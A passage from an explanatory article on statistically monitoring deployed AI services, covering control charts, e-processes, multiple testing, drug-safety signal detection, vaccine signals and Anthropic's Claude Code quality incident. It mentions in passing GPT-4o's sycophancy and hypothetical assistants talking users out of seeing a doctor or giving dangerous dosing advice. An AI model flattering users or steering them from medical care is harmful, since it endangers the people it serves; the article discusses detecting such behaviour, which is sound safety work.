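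Setting a limit directly from the most extreme baseline values, without assuming a bell curve, takes even more data. Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, note that this approach needs far more than 1,000 observations for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. For a daily metric, that means more than three years. They propose a resampling method that needs less data, with a correction because the simple version underestimated the variation.

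### The Shewhart chart

A Shewhart chart compares each new value with limits at

μ ± 3σ

where μ is the baseline average and σ the standard deviation. The invented service has an average of 2.0% and a total daily standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, so its limits are 1.67% and 2.33%. If the daily values are independent and follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them will fall outside when nothing has changed. The *average run length*, the mean number of observations before an alarm, is then 1/0.0027, or about 370 days. It is only an average: the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is about 8%.

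Setting the limits at three standard deviations is a convention. Maghsoodloo explains that a false alarm in a factory is expensive because it stops production, so designers made false alarms very rare. An AI company might accept more of them if each one only requires an engineer to look at a dashboard.

The textbook formula for a proportion ignores overdispersion and uses only sampling error, which is 0.044 points for the invented service. David Laney's adjustment, published in 2002, multiplies that error by a factor estimated from the data. The team divides each day's deviation from the average by that day's sampling error, then uses the moving range to measure how much the resulting scores vary. If sampling were the only source of variation, the factor would be 1. For the invented service it is about 2.5, which brings the limits back to roughly 2.0% ± 0.33 points. The adjustment also allows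 for days with different numbers of graded responses. Because it relies on the moving range, it has the same weakness when neighboring days are alike.

These limits detect changes in a metric but don't measure harm. Engineers calculate control limits from the process and base specification limits on what the customer needs, and the textbook warns against drawing both on one chart. A detected change may be harmless, and a chart raises no alarm while a bad situation is stable. For example, the metric would be in control if 15,000 people were emotionally reliant on the invented service every week.

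Shewhart charts detect large changes quickly but small ones slowly. Suppose the service's true refusal rate rises permanently from 2.0% to 2.11%, an increase of one standard deviation. The upper limit was three standard deviations above the old average but is only two above the new one, so the chance of crossing it is about 2.3% a day. The wait for an alarm averages 1/0.0228, or 44 days, and exceeds 100 days in one case out of ten.

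The traditional way to speed up detection is to add *run rules*, which trigger an alarm for suspicious patterns inside the limits, such as seven consecutive points on the same side of the average. Each added rule can also cause false alarms. SigmaXL, which sells charting software, simulated a chart with its eight standard rules and found that the average number of points before a false alarm fell from 370 to about 88.5. For a daily metric, that is about four false alarms a year instead of one.

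### CUSUM and EWMA charts

A better way to detect small changes is to accumulate evidence over several days. The *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, first converts each value to a standardized score, y = (x − μ)/σ. To detect increases, it then calculates

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

and raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. A matching sum detects decreases. The allowance k is subtracted every day, so that the sum keeps falling back to zero when nothing has changed.

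Suppose the invented service records refusal rates of 2.15%, 2.08%, 2.20%, 2.17%, 2.12% and 2.25% on six consecutive days. None is outside the Shewhart limits. With k = 0.5, the sum starts from zero and rises to 0.9, 1.1, 2.4, 3.5, 4.0 and 5.8. If h is 5, the alarm comes on the sixth day. The last time the sum was zero is a reasonable rough estimate of when the change began.

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that k should be half the size of the change the team most wants to detect. With that choice, the CUSUM detects a change of that size faster, on average, than any other chart with the same average run length between false alarms. This works because a value more than halfway to the new level is more likely if the process has changed than if it hasn't, so it should count as evidence of change.

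The *exponentially weighted moving average* chart, or EWMA, smooths the data instead:

zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, today's value contributes 20% of the average, yesterday's 16%, and so on. The limits are

μ ± Lσ √( (λ/(2 − λ)) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ] )

The limits widen over the first few days and then settle. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, those for the invented service settle at about 2.0% ± 0.11 percentage points. They are narrower than the Shewhart limits because an average varies less than a single day's value.

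The textbook's average run lengths, converted here to the invented service, show how the charts compare in days:

| True refusal rate | Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2) | EWMA (λ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00% | 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 2.055% | 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 2.11% | 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 2.22% | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
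| 2.33% | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

JMP, a maker of statistics software, gives almost identical figures for a shift of one standard deviation: 43.96 for the Shewhart chart and 10.4 for the CUSUM. The CUSUM therefore detects this shift about four times as fast, and it has fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more, which is why many factories run both. An AI company has good reason to do the same, because a broken filter can cause a sudden jump while a series of small updates causes a gradual rise.

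The team can also make a CUSUM more sensitive just after a known change, such as the launch of a new version. Starting C at h/2 instead of zero reduces the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 days to 6.4, if the shift is present from the start. The average time between false alarms falls only from 465 days to 430.

All these figures assume that the days are independent, but the refusal rate follows a weekly cycle. Removing that cycle makes detection much faster. In the invented service, differences between weekdays and weekends alone produce a standard deviation of about 0.09 points, compared with 0.11 in total. Without them, the standard deviation falls to about 0.06 points, and a rise to 2.11% is 1.8 standard deviations instead of one. A Shewhart chart would then detect the rise in about 9 days and a CUSUM in fewer than 5. For this change, accounting for the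 day of the week helps a Shewhart chart as much as replacing it with a CUSUM.

### Charts for rare events

Daily rates work poorly for extremely rare behaviors. Suppose reviewers at the invented service confirm one case of a severe failure every ten days on average. Most daily counts are zero, so the bell curve no longer fits. Charts for rare events instead track the gap between consecutive cases, which a g-chart measures in responses and a t-chart measures in time.

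Short gaps between cases suggest that the rate has risen, but one short gap is weak evidence. If cases come at random every ten days on average, two would have to occur within 20 minutes of each other to be as unlikely as a point above a Shewhart chart's upper limit. Adding several gaps together is more practical. Four consecutive gaps total 40 days on average, and a total of less than about 4.6 days would be equally unlikely.

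### Why a daily significance test fails

The 5% error rate of an ordinary significance test applies to a single test. If a team runs one every day, as many would, and raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent tests is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Testing the accumulated data after each new batch causes the same problem, though more slowly because the tests reuse earlier data. With ten equally spaced tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. That chance approaches certainty as testing continues, so a p-value below 0.05 can result from repeated testing alone.

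Li measured the damage in an experiment that used a fixed set of human-labeled examples, or anchors, to detect changes in a grader. Each simulated stream contained 1,200 items, and at every fifth item the grader rescored one of 200 anchors. Li ran 60 streams on each of two datasets, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. Some streams kept the same grader and scoring prompt throughout. In the others, starting at item 300, Li either replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash or gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a stricter scoring prompt.

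Li used three methods to monitor the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels. The first was a rolling z-test that compared the recent average with the baseline at the 5% level after every rescoring, which Li describes as standard industry practice. The second was the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, with a threshold that Li set using 60 separate streams that contained no change. The third was an e-process, a sequential test that remains valid however often the data are checked. The table lists the figure for assistant answers first, then the figure for summaries.

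| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Lenient grader detected | Strict prompt detected | Median delay for strict prompt, in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% | 138 / 72 |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% | 530 / 248 |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% | 370 / 205 |

The z-test's apparent speed is misleading, because it raised an alarm on all 60 streams of assistant answers. Sixteen of those alarms came before anything had changed, and the other 44 were apparent detections. The contrast between the e-process and Page–Hinkley is less certain, because Li designed the e-process monitor and tested only one stream length.

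### Betting against "nothing has changed"

An e-process is easiest to understand as the wealth of a bettor who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the metric has changed. If nothing has changed, the odds are fair and no betting strategy can make money on average, so growing wealth is evidence of change.

For the invented service, a bettor looking for a rise of one standard deviation could multiply the wealth each day by

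exp(yᵢ − 0.5)

where yᵢ is the same standardized score as before. If the rate is unchanged and the scores follow a bell curve, this factor averages exactly 1. On a typical unchanged day, with y = 0, the bettor is left with 61% of the previous day's money. On a typical day after the rise, with y = 1, the wealth grows by 65%.

The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a bettor in such a game has little chance of ever becoming rich:

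P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 1/α dollars. If this happened with a probability greater than α, the average final wealth would exceed α × 1/α, or one dollar, and the game would not be fair. A team that wants at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm can therefore raise the alarm when the wealth reaches 100 dollars. It can check every day or every minute without weakening the guarantee. In the six-day example, the wealth would be 57 dollars after the fifth day and 336 after the sixth, so the alarm would again come on day six.

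The CUSUM did the same on that day because, with k = 0.5, its sum is the logarithm of this bettor's wealth, except that the bettor restarts with one dollar whenever the wealth falls below that. The sum reaches a limit of h = 5 when the wealth has grown 148-fold (e⁵) since the last restart. The restarts keep the chart sensitive to new shifts, but they also make a false alarm certain eventually, so a CUSUM can guarantee only a long average time between false alarms.

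Without refills, the simple bettor would be almost bankrupt after 100 quiet days and would need months to recover when a real change came. Li's method avoids this by basing the size of each bet on past evidence, so the bettor risks little when nothing seems to be changing. Each factor has the form 1 + λᵢ(q − gᵢ), with q and gᵢ swapped to detect changes in the opposite direction. The latest gap between grader and human scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is gᵢ, its baseline average is q, and λᵢ is the size of the bet, chosen before the team sees gᵢ. Because the gap is bounded, the guarantee holds even if the gaps are not normally distributed. Another approach, the e-detector, starts a new bettor at every observation and combines their wealth, which gives a guaranteed average run length like that of a CUSUM. Vaccine safety monitoring uses a related sequential test called MaxSPRT.

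Li also ran a second e-process on the product's own scores, to determine whether the product or the grader had changed. If the anchors trigger an alarm before the product scores do, or within a set window of items afterward, the method attributes the change to the grader. With the stricter prompt on assistant answers, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 10 of 60 streams with a 50-item window, and in 3 of 60 with a 300-item window. The method was unreliable with too few anchors. In a test with a larger artificial change, using 50 anchors rescored at every twentieth item, it attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams where only the grader had changed, an error that could have led a company to roll back a healthy model.

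Simple thresholds can match e-processes in some settings. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares a single threshold, set using labeled examples, with two monitors based on e-processes. All three checked individual outputs as a model produced them, including solutions to math problems and replies to malicious requests. The threshold detected a similar share of the bad outputs, and detected them earlier. One e-process monitor also exceeded the false-alarm limit it was designed to meet on Mistral-7B's math solutions at the two strictest settings, probably because it had to estimate the odds from data. Schirmer and colleagues could calibrate the threshold for a whole output because each output ends. E-processes are more useful for monitoring a service, which has no natural end, because they allow checking to continue indefinitely.

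### Many metrics at once

Real dashboards track many metrics. If the invented service tracks 20 metrics in each of 50 segments, such as languages or age groups, it has 1,000 charts. If each chart has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm per day, the service can expect 2.7 false alarms a day, or nearly 1,000 a year.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 10% a day, each of the 1,000 charts is allowed a 0.01% chance, which puts its limits at 3.9 standard deviations. This lowers recall because many real changes no longer reach the limit.

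*False-discovery control* allows some false alarms as long as they remain a small share of all alarms. In the method that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, the team sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/m) × q

It then flags that chart and every chart with a smaller p-value. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged charts is at most q. The rule becomes more lenient when more charts have changed.

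Suppose a bad system prompt moves 100 of the 1,000 charts by three standard deviations each. On the first day, the expected results are:

| Rule | False alarms on a day without changes | Real changes flagged, out of 100 | False alarms on the day of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limits | 2.7 | 50 | 2.4 |
| Bonferroni, 10% a day | 0.1 | 19 | 0.1 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 10% | 0.1 | 61 | 6 |

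False-discovery control is clearly better here, with 61% recall, though it also produces six false alarms. The advantage disappears when a change affects only one chart. If refusals rise in a single language, that language's p-value must pass nearly the same test as under Bonferroni, and recall is again about 19%. A team worried about harm to small groups cannot rely on false-discovery control to find it quickly.

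Strict limits delay detection much less when a chart accumulates evidence over time. Suppose a service allows only one false alarm every 465 days across all 1,000 charts. A Shewhart chart would need limits so wide that it would take more than 20 years on average to detect a rise of one standard deviation. A CUSUM would need its h raised from 5 to about 12, which by a standard approximation lengthens the average delay from 10 days to only 24. Both figures assume that the data follow a bell curve even at very unlikely values. This is rarely exactly true, so the real number of false alarms would probably be higher.

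Dividing traffic into segments also makes each measurement noisier. With 2,000 graded responses a day per segment, a refusal rate of 2.0% has a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points from sampling error alone, so the rate in one language would have to rise to almost 3% to cross a three-sigma limit. Combining a week of data helps, as does dropping segments that nobody would act on.

Alarm limits that ignore sample size can produce many false alarms in small segments. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five common drift detectors for 30 simulated days on census records with 14 columns. Every day's batch was a random draw from the same data, so every alarm was false. One detector was the population stability index, which compares histograms and is common in credit scoring. At its customary threshold of 0.2, it raised an alarm on all 30 days in every run with 50 records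 a day. The average fell to 12 days with 150 records, 1.6 with 200, and practically zero with 300 or more. With ten bins, random sampling alone gives a batch of 50 an average index of about 0.18, so some of the 14 columns will almost always exceed 0.2.

The other detectors raised few false alarms, but some also missed real changes. When Singh gradually shifted people's ages in the data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions at the point where they differ most, detected the strongest shift on up to 90% of days. A classifier trained to tell new records from old ones did so on at most 46%, and a method called maximum mean discrepancy detected almost nothing. A low false-alarm rate is therefore a reason to choose a detector only if the detector has also been shown to find changes.

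Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed counts are identical with and without it. The counts for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test are also lower than chance alone should produce in a single test at the 5% level, so they may not apply to other data.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

Experiments in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* suggest that it is risky to reuse alarm limits tuned on one model for the next. The experiments used 100-turn dialogues in which a model had to track changing quantities, such as warehouse stock. In some dialogues, the questions became harder at set points, which lowered accuracy.

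The study also tested a CUSUM on accuracy with settings developed on GPT-4o-mini. Within 33 turns of a change, it raised an alarm in only 6 of 18 dialogues on Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. A revised CUSUM, designed after those results were known, compared each dialogue with its own first 30 turns. It detected changes in 13 of 18 dialogues on GPT-4o-mini and 14 of 18 on Llama. But it raised no false alarms in 12 unchanged dialogues on GPT-4o-mini and 3 in 12 on Llama, so the threshold did not transfer between the two models even when each dialogue served as its own baseline.

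These samples are small, and the models are old and were doing arithmetic. The difference between 0 and 3 false alarms in 12 dialogues could be chance, and 12 dialogues without a false alarm are weak evidence that the rate for GPT-4o-mini is low. If a rule raises no alarm in n unchanged streams, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, which is 22% for 12 streams. To show that the rate is below 5%, a team would need 59 unchanged streams without an alarm.

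Single conversations also contain too little information to reveal modest changes. According to the study, if accuracy is normally 80%, the smallest drop that a 20-turn average from one conversation can reliably detect is about 24 percentage points, at a 5% false-alarm rate for a single check. Combining 18 conversations reduces this to 5 points. Allowing for 67 checks instead of one raises these minimums to 38 and 9 points. A service with millions of users can combine far more conversations, so its main difficulty is obtaining a valid baseline for each new version.

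*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* recommends rebuilding old guarantees after a confirmed change in the system's behavior. For a new version, that could mean waiting weeks for a baseline when faults are most likely. A holdback group kept on the old version shortens the wait. The team can chart the difference between the two versions' refusal rates, which should be zero if they behave the same way, so it does not need a new average. With 50,000 graded responses per group, a CUSUM would detect a rise of 0.11 points in about a week if the day-to-day variation cancels out.

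## Find problems in user reports with methods from drug safety

OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy, so control charts could not have caught it in GPT-4o, but users noticed and complained. People often find problems that automated monitors miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The hard part is recognizing a new fault among the complaints that arrive every day.

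Drug regulators have worked on this problem for decades because clinical trials miss rare harms. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of containing no case. Trials also tend to exclude people with several illnesses and end before slow harms appear. Regulators therefore also rely on *spontaneous reports*, which are reports of suspected side effects from medicines already on sale. The European database, EudraVigilance, received about 1.77 million reports in 2025, including follow-ups, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

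Spontaneous reports have no denominator. A regulator with 50 reports of liver damage does not know how many people took the drug, or how many suffered liver damage and didn't report it. An AI company can count the conversations each model version handled, but it still doesn't know what share of harmed users complain, and that share can change overnight if a newspaper runs a story or a designer moves the feedback button.

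### Comparing complaints with other complaints

Regulators get around the missing denominator with *disproportionality analysis*, which compares the mix of reports about one drug with the mix for all other drugs. Suppose the invented service has 11,000 complaints on file, including some from users who say the assistant talked them out of seeing a doctor.

| | Mention the problem | Other complaints | Total |
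|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| Other versions | 60 | 8,940 | 9,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio*, or PRR, divides the problem's share of complaints about the new version by its share of complaints about the others:

PRR = (40 / 2,000) / (60 / 9,000) = 2.0% / 0.67% = 3.0

A chi-square statistic measures how hard the difference would be to explain by chance. If a, b, c and d are the four inner cells, read row by row, and N is the total number of complaints, then

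χ² = N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here it comes to about 32. Chance alone would push it above 4 in about one table in 22.

The customary criteria come from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001), which studied British reports on newly marketed drugs. The criteria are at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square of at least 4. The 40 complaints easily meet all three.

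The PRR depends partly on how many other complaints users make, so a PRR of 3.0 doesn't mean that the new version triples the risk. If its engineers had also fixed unrelated bugs, halving the other complaints from 1,960 to 980, the PRR would be 5.9, even though the same number of users would have reported being talked out of seeing a doctor. A company should therefore also calculate complaints per million conversations, which regulators usually cannot do. However, that rate rises when publicity about the new version prompts more complaints of every kind, whereas the PRR stays roughly the same.

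### Small counts

The PRR is unreliable when there are few complaints. If three users of the new version and one user of another version mentioned a problem, the PRR would be 13.5 and the chi-square 8.7. This would meet all three criteria, although the counts differ by only two complaints.

Bayesian measures deal with this by pulling ratios based on few reports toward 1, the value expected if nothing is unusual. The *information component*, or IC, compares the observed number of reports, O, with the expected number, E:

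IC = log₂[(O + ½) / (E + ½)]

An IC of 1 means about twice as many reports as expected. Adding the halves pulls the ratio toward 1, mainly when the counts are small. To count a result as a signal, analysts usually require the lower end of the 95% interval, IC025, to be above zero. For the four complaints, E is 2,000 × 4 / 11,000, or 0.73. The IC is 1.5, but its lower bound is about −0.6, so there is no signal. For the original 100 complaints, E is 18.2 and the IC is only 1.1, but its lower bound is about 0.6, so there is a signal.

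The other common measure is the *empirical Bayes geometric mean*, or EBGM. It estimates the ratio of observed to expected reports, adjusted toward the ratios typical of the whole database. The usual cutoff requires the lower bound of its 90% interval, EBGM05, to exceed 2. With the simplified formula in *Safety assessment of laronidase*, a study of reports on an enzyme treatment, the 40 complaints have a ratio of 2.2 and a lower bound of about 1.6, so they would not meet the cutoff.

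So the same complaints count as a signal under two of the customary rules but not the third. *Safety assessment of laronidase* describes the PRR as sensitive but not very specific, and the Bayesian measures as specific but not very sensitive. *Risk of drug-related aggression in pediatric populations* counted a signal only when all the measures it used agreed, and did not rely on p-values because even trivial differences become statistically significant in a very large database.

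The choice of formula matters less than the choice of cutoff. According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, a European research project called PROTECT found that analysts could pick whichever statistic was easiest to use and interpret. The cutoff determined how early they found problems and how many signals they had to review. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) adds that analysts with too many false signals should raise the required number of reports rather than the required ratio. A high required ratio would exclude real harms that a drug makes only moderately more common. The guideline recommends requiring fewer reports for children because there are fewer reports about them.

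No cutoff works equally well everywhere. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a comparison across several databases in which no method was consistently best. A company would have to test whether its rule, applied to its own old complaints, detects faults it has since confirmed, much as researchers have done with reports on the withdrawn painkiller rofecoxib. It would also have to allow for multiple testing, since 200 kinds of complaint and ten model versions produce 2,000 tables to test.

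### How many signals prove real

Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 new drugs with many reports and found 481 signals. On review, 70% were known reactions, 13% probably came from the illness under treatment, and 17%, or about 82, needed further evaluation. Most of the signals pointed to real reactions, which suggests that the method works, but only about one in six would give a team looking for new problems something to investigate.

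Staff at the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025. They closed 894 (74%) without finding enough evidence to continue, and sent only 33 (2.7%) to the agency's safety committee. National regulators sent another 27. By the end of the year, the committee had finished assessing 39 of these 60, and 26 had led to changes in product information, such as an added side effect. One, about a chikungunya vaccine in elderly people, led to a wider review, and the committee considered routine monitoring sufficient for the other 12.

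Precision therefore rises from a few percent at the first review to about two-thirds among the cases the committee completed. A high error rate is acceptable at an early stage if a wrong signal takes up a reviewer's afternoon, but it would not be if every signal stopped sales of a drug. Extra screening does not necessarily find more problems. In a pilot from 2018 to 2025, drug companies searched the same database and submitted 61 signals, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one.

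### From signal to recommendation

European law defines a signal as information that suggests a possible new causal link, or a new aspect of a known one, and that is likely enough to justify checking. A signal begins an inquiry. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) divides that inquiry into stages, set out here with a possible equivalent for the invented service. (The agency planned to revise the guideline in 2026, after the end of the companies' pilot scheme.)

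| Stage | European drug safety | The 40 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Analysts find a suspicious combination of drug and event | The PRR passes the service's criteria |
| Validation | They check whether the evidence justifies further analysis | Staff remove duplicates and read the conversations |
| Confirmation | A designated regulator decides within 30 days whether the committee should examine it | A safety manager outside the product team decides whether to open an inquiry |
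| Prioritization | The committee judges how urgent it is | The manager considers severity, the number of users exposed and the alternatives |
| Assessment | Companies have two months to supply data, and the committee has two more to assess them | Engineers test both versions and search random conversations for the same behavior |
| Recommendation | Options range from no action to new warnings, studies or a wider review | Options range from closing the case to withdrawing the version |

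Under the guideline, even a confirmed signal does not establish that the drug caused the event. A "refuted" signal means only that assessors could not establish a causal link at that point.

Much of validation is reading reports to check whether the reaction is already on the label, whether the timing fits, whether the patient had another likely cause, and whether several reports describe the same case. Duplicates are a large problem, and the European agency assessed 202,820 suspected pairs in 2025. An AI company would get duplicates when one user files six complaints about the same incident, or when hundreds of people repost the same screenshot. It also needs a rule for counting a single fault that harms many people, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem in AI incident reporting.

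Reviewers give extra weight to a report if the reaction stopped when the patient came off the drug and returned when they took it again. Doctors can rarely give the drug again to test this, because it may injure the patient. Engineers can easily run a similar test on a chatbot. They can run the 40 conversations 100 times each on the old and new versions, and count how often each version advises against seeing a doctor. If the rates are equal, something other than the new version probably explains the complaints, though the test can miss faults that depend on a user's stored memories or on a long session.

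Four months of assessment would be too slow for a model that the company may replace within weeks, but European regulators can act sooner. A drug company that learns of a grave and urgent problem has three working days to report it, and regulators can restrict a medicine before the formal assessment ends. They also keep a list of *designated medical events*, serious conditions that medicines often cause, and analysts review every report of one regardless of the statistics. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) proposes something similar for AI, with escalation based on the severity of a case and the vulnerability of the user instead of the number of incidents. For the invented service, a credible report that the assistant encouraged a suicide should go to a person the same day, even if the PRR is below 1.

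### Checking every week with MaxSPRT

Disproportionality analysis takes a snapshot of the reports. Vaccine programs need a method for checking week after week, because they vaccinate millions of people within months. Many have used the *maximized sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT, which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues described in 2011. It compares the number of events so far, c, with the number expected if the vaccine is harmless, μ. When c is larger than μ, the test statistic is

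LLR = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

and otherwise it is zero. Older sequential tests required analysts to choose in advance the size of the increase they were looking for, such as a doubling. MaxSPRT uses whatever increase fits the data best at the time, c/μ, so it can detect both a small rise and a large one.

The alarm limit depends on how long the monitoring will last. It is about 3.5 for a 5% chance of any false alarm before the expected number of events reaches 10. Suppose the invented service's old version drew one severe complaint per million conversations, and the new version has now handled 4 million, so the company would expect four complaints. The statistic would be 3.2 with ten complaints and 4.1 with eleven, so the alarm would go off at eleven. A single test at the 5% level would have required only nine, and the extra two are needed because the company can check the data at any time.

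The statistic is closely related to the bettor's wealth in an e-process. For a bettor who bets on a fixed increase, the 5% limit is 20 dollars. MaxSPRT in effect lets the bettor choose the best bet in hindsight, an unfair advantage, so its limit is higher, equivalent to about 32 dollars.

The result is reliable only if the expected number, μ, is accurate. If a new feedback form doubles the share of users who complain, c will rise but μ, which is based on old rates, will not. Vaccine researchers often use a comparison group from the same period instead of old rates, such as people vaccinated a few weeks earlier. An AI company could do the same with a holdback group on the old version, provided that both groups see the same feedback form.

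### Two vaccine signals

On April 13, 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Their joint statement cited six cases of blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, combined with low platelet levels, among more than 6.8 million doses, or fewer than one case per million. All six cases occurred in women aged 18 to 48, within 6 to 13 days after vaccination.

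Six cases were enough because this combination is otherwise very rare, and because European regulators had just linked it to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. Doctors also needed to know quickly, since heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make these patients worse. Americans could get two other vaccines in the meantime. During the pause the agencies looked for more cases, which brought the total to 15 among about 8 million doses, with a rate of about 7 per million in women aged 18 to 49. They ended the pause after ten days and added a warning. By March 2022 they had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal, and that May the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take another one.

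The second signal was based on many more cases but proved much weaker. In January 2023 the CDC and FDA announced a possible link between Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster and ischemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery. The signal came from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a monitoring network that uses health records. Among roughly 550,000 people aged 65 and over, 130 had an ischemic stroke within three weeks of the booster. The rate was about one and a half times that of the following three weeks.

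But strokes are common at that age, and a ratio of 1.5 in one network could be due to chance or to some difference between the periods. The agencies did not find the same pattern in Medicare data, veterans' health records, spontaneous reports, Pfizer's own database or data from other countries. They published the signal but left their advice on vaccination unchanged. In a 2024 paper, Lu and colleagues analyzed data on 5.4 million Medicare patients who had received an updated booster from Pfizer or Moderna. They found no overall increase in strokes, though there was a slight one among people who had received a strong flu vaccine at the same visit.

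If the agencies had ranked the two signals by number of cases, they would have acted on the wrong one. The clot signal stood out because almost nothing else could explain the cases, the harm was grave, and substitutes made a pause tolerable. Six transcripts in which a new version of an assistant gives the same dangerous dosing instruction resemble the clots. A 50% rise in complaints about feeling low after a chat is more like the strokes, and the sensible response is to look for it in other data first.

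### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The clearest published account of an AI company tracing complaints to their causes is about quality, not safety. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained why users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic traced the reports to three separate changes, none of which involved retraining a model or affected developers who used the models directly through the API.

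| Change | Live | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Less intelligent work |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Instruction in the system prompt to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code |

The first was a deliberate tradeoff. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Internal tests had indicated that this would make the model much faster and only slightly less capable, but users objected. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and after more complaints the company reversed the change. Its tests had measured the drop in capability, but it learned from the complaints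 that it had misjudged how much the drop mattered.

The second was a true fault. To make it cheaper to resume a session after a break, Anthropic wrote code to delete the model's old reasoning once when a session had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made the code delete it again at every later turn. Claude kept working without its reasoning for earlier choices. The bug also made the system reprocess text it would normally have stored, which Anthropic believes is why some users separately reported hitting their usage limits too soon. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

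The third change limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Because the changes reached different users at different times, the complaints looked like a vague general decline. The company credits users with making the fixes possible, particularly those who sent reports through the product's feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026)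 describes the most thorough of these outside efforts, in which Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first toward editing code straight away. The symptoms Laurenzo reported largely match Anthropic's account, though not all of Laurenzo's claims do.

Disproportionality analysis might have shortened the search for the second fault. Suppose the invented service has a similar bug and receives 1,000 complaints a week, 100 of them about sessions resumed after a break. Normally 3% of complaints mention forgetfulness. If the bug triples that share among complaints about resumed sessions, the weekly total rises from 30 to 36, which is well within chance variation. But 9 of the 100 complaints about resumed sessions would mention forgetfulness, against 27 of the 900 others. The PRR is 3.0 and the chi-square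 9.3, so a week of complaints would be enough for a signal. This works only if each complaint is logged with the session's state and the software version, and if someone thinks to split the data by idle time.

The method would have been less useful for the third change, which reached the whole product at once and left no unaffected current users for comparison. Anthropic has since promised to gradually roll out any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, with "soak periods" in which the change stays in limited use before going further. A gradual rollout limits the damage and also provides the second row of the two-by-two table, the reports from users who don't yet have the change.

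Failing to confirm a signal also does not refute it. Some users told Fortune that they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's first response, which they took to mean that nothing was wrong. A company that is still investigating can say that it has received the reports but has not yet reproduced the problem.

### Publicity, masking and silence

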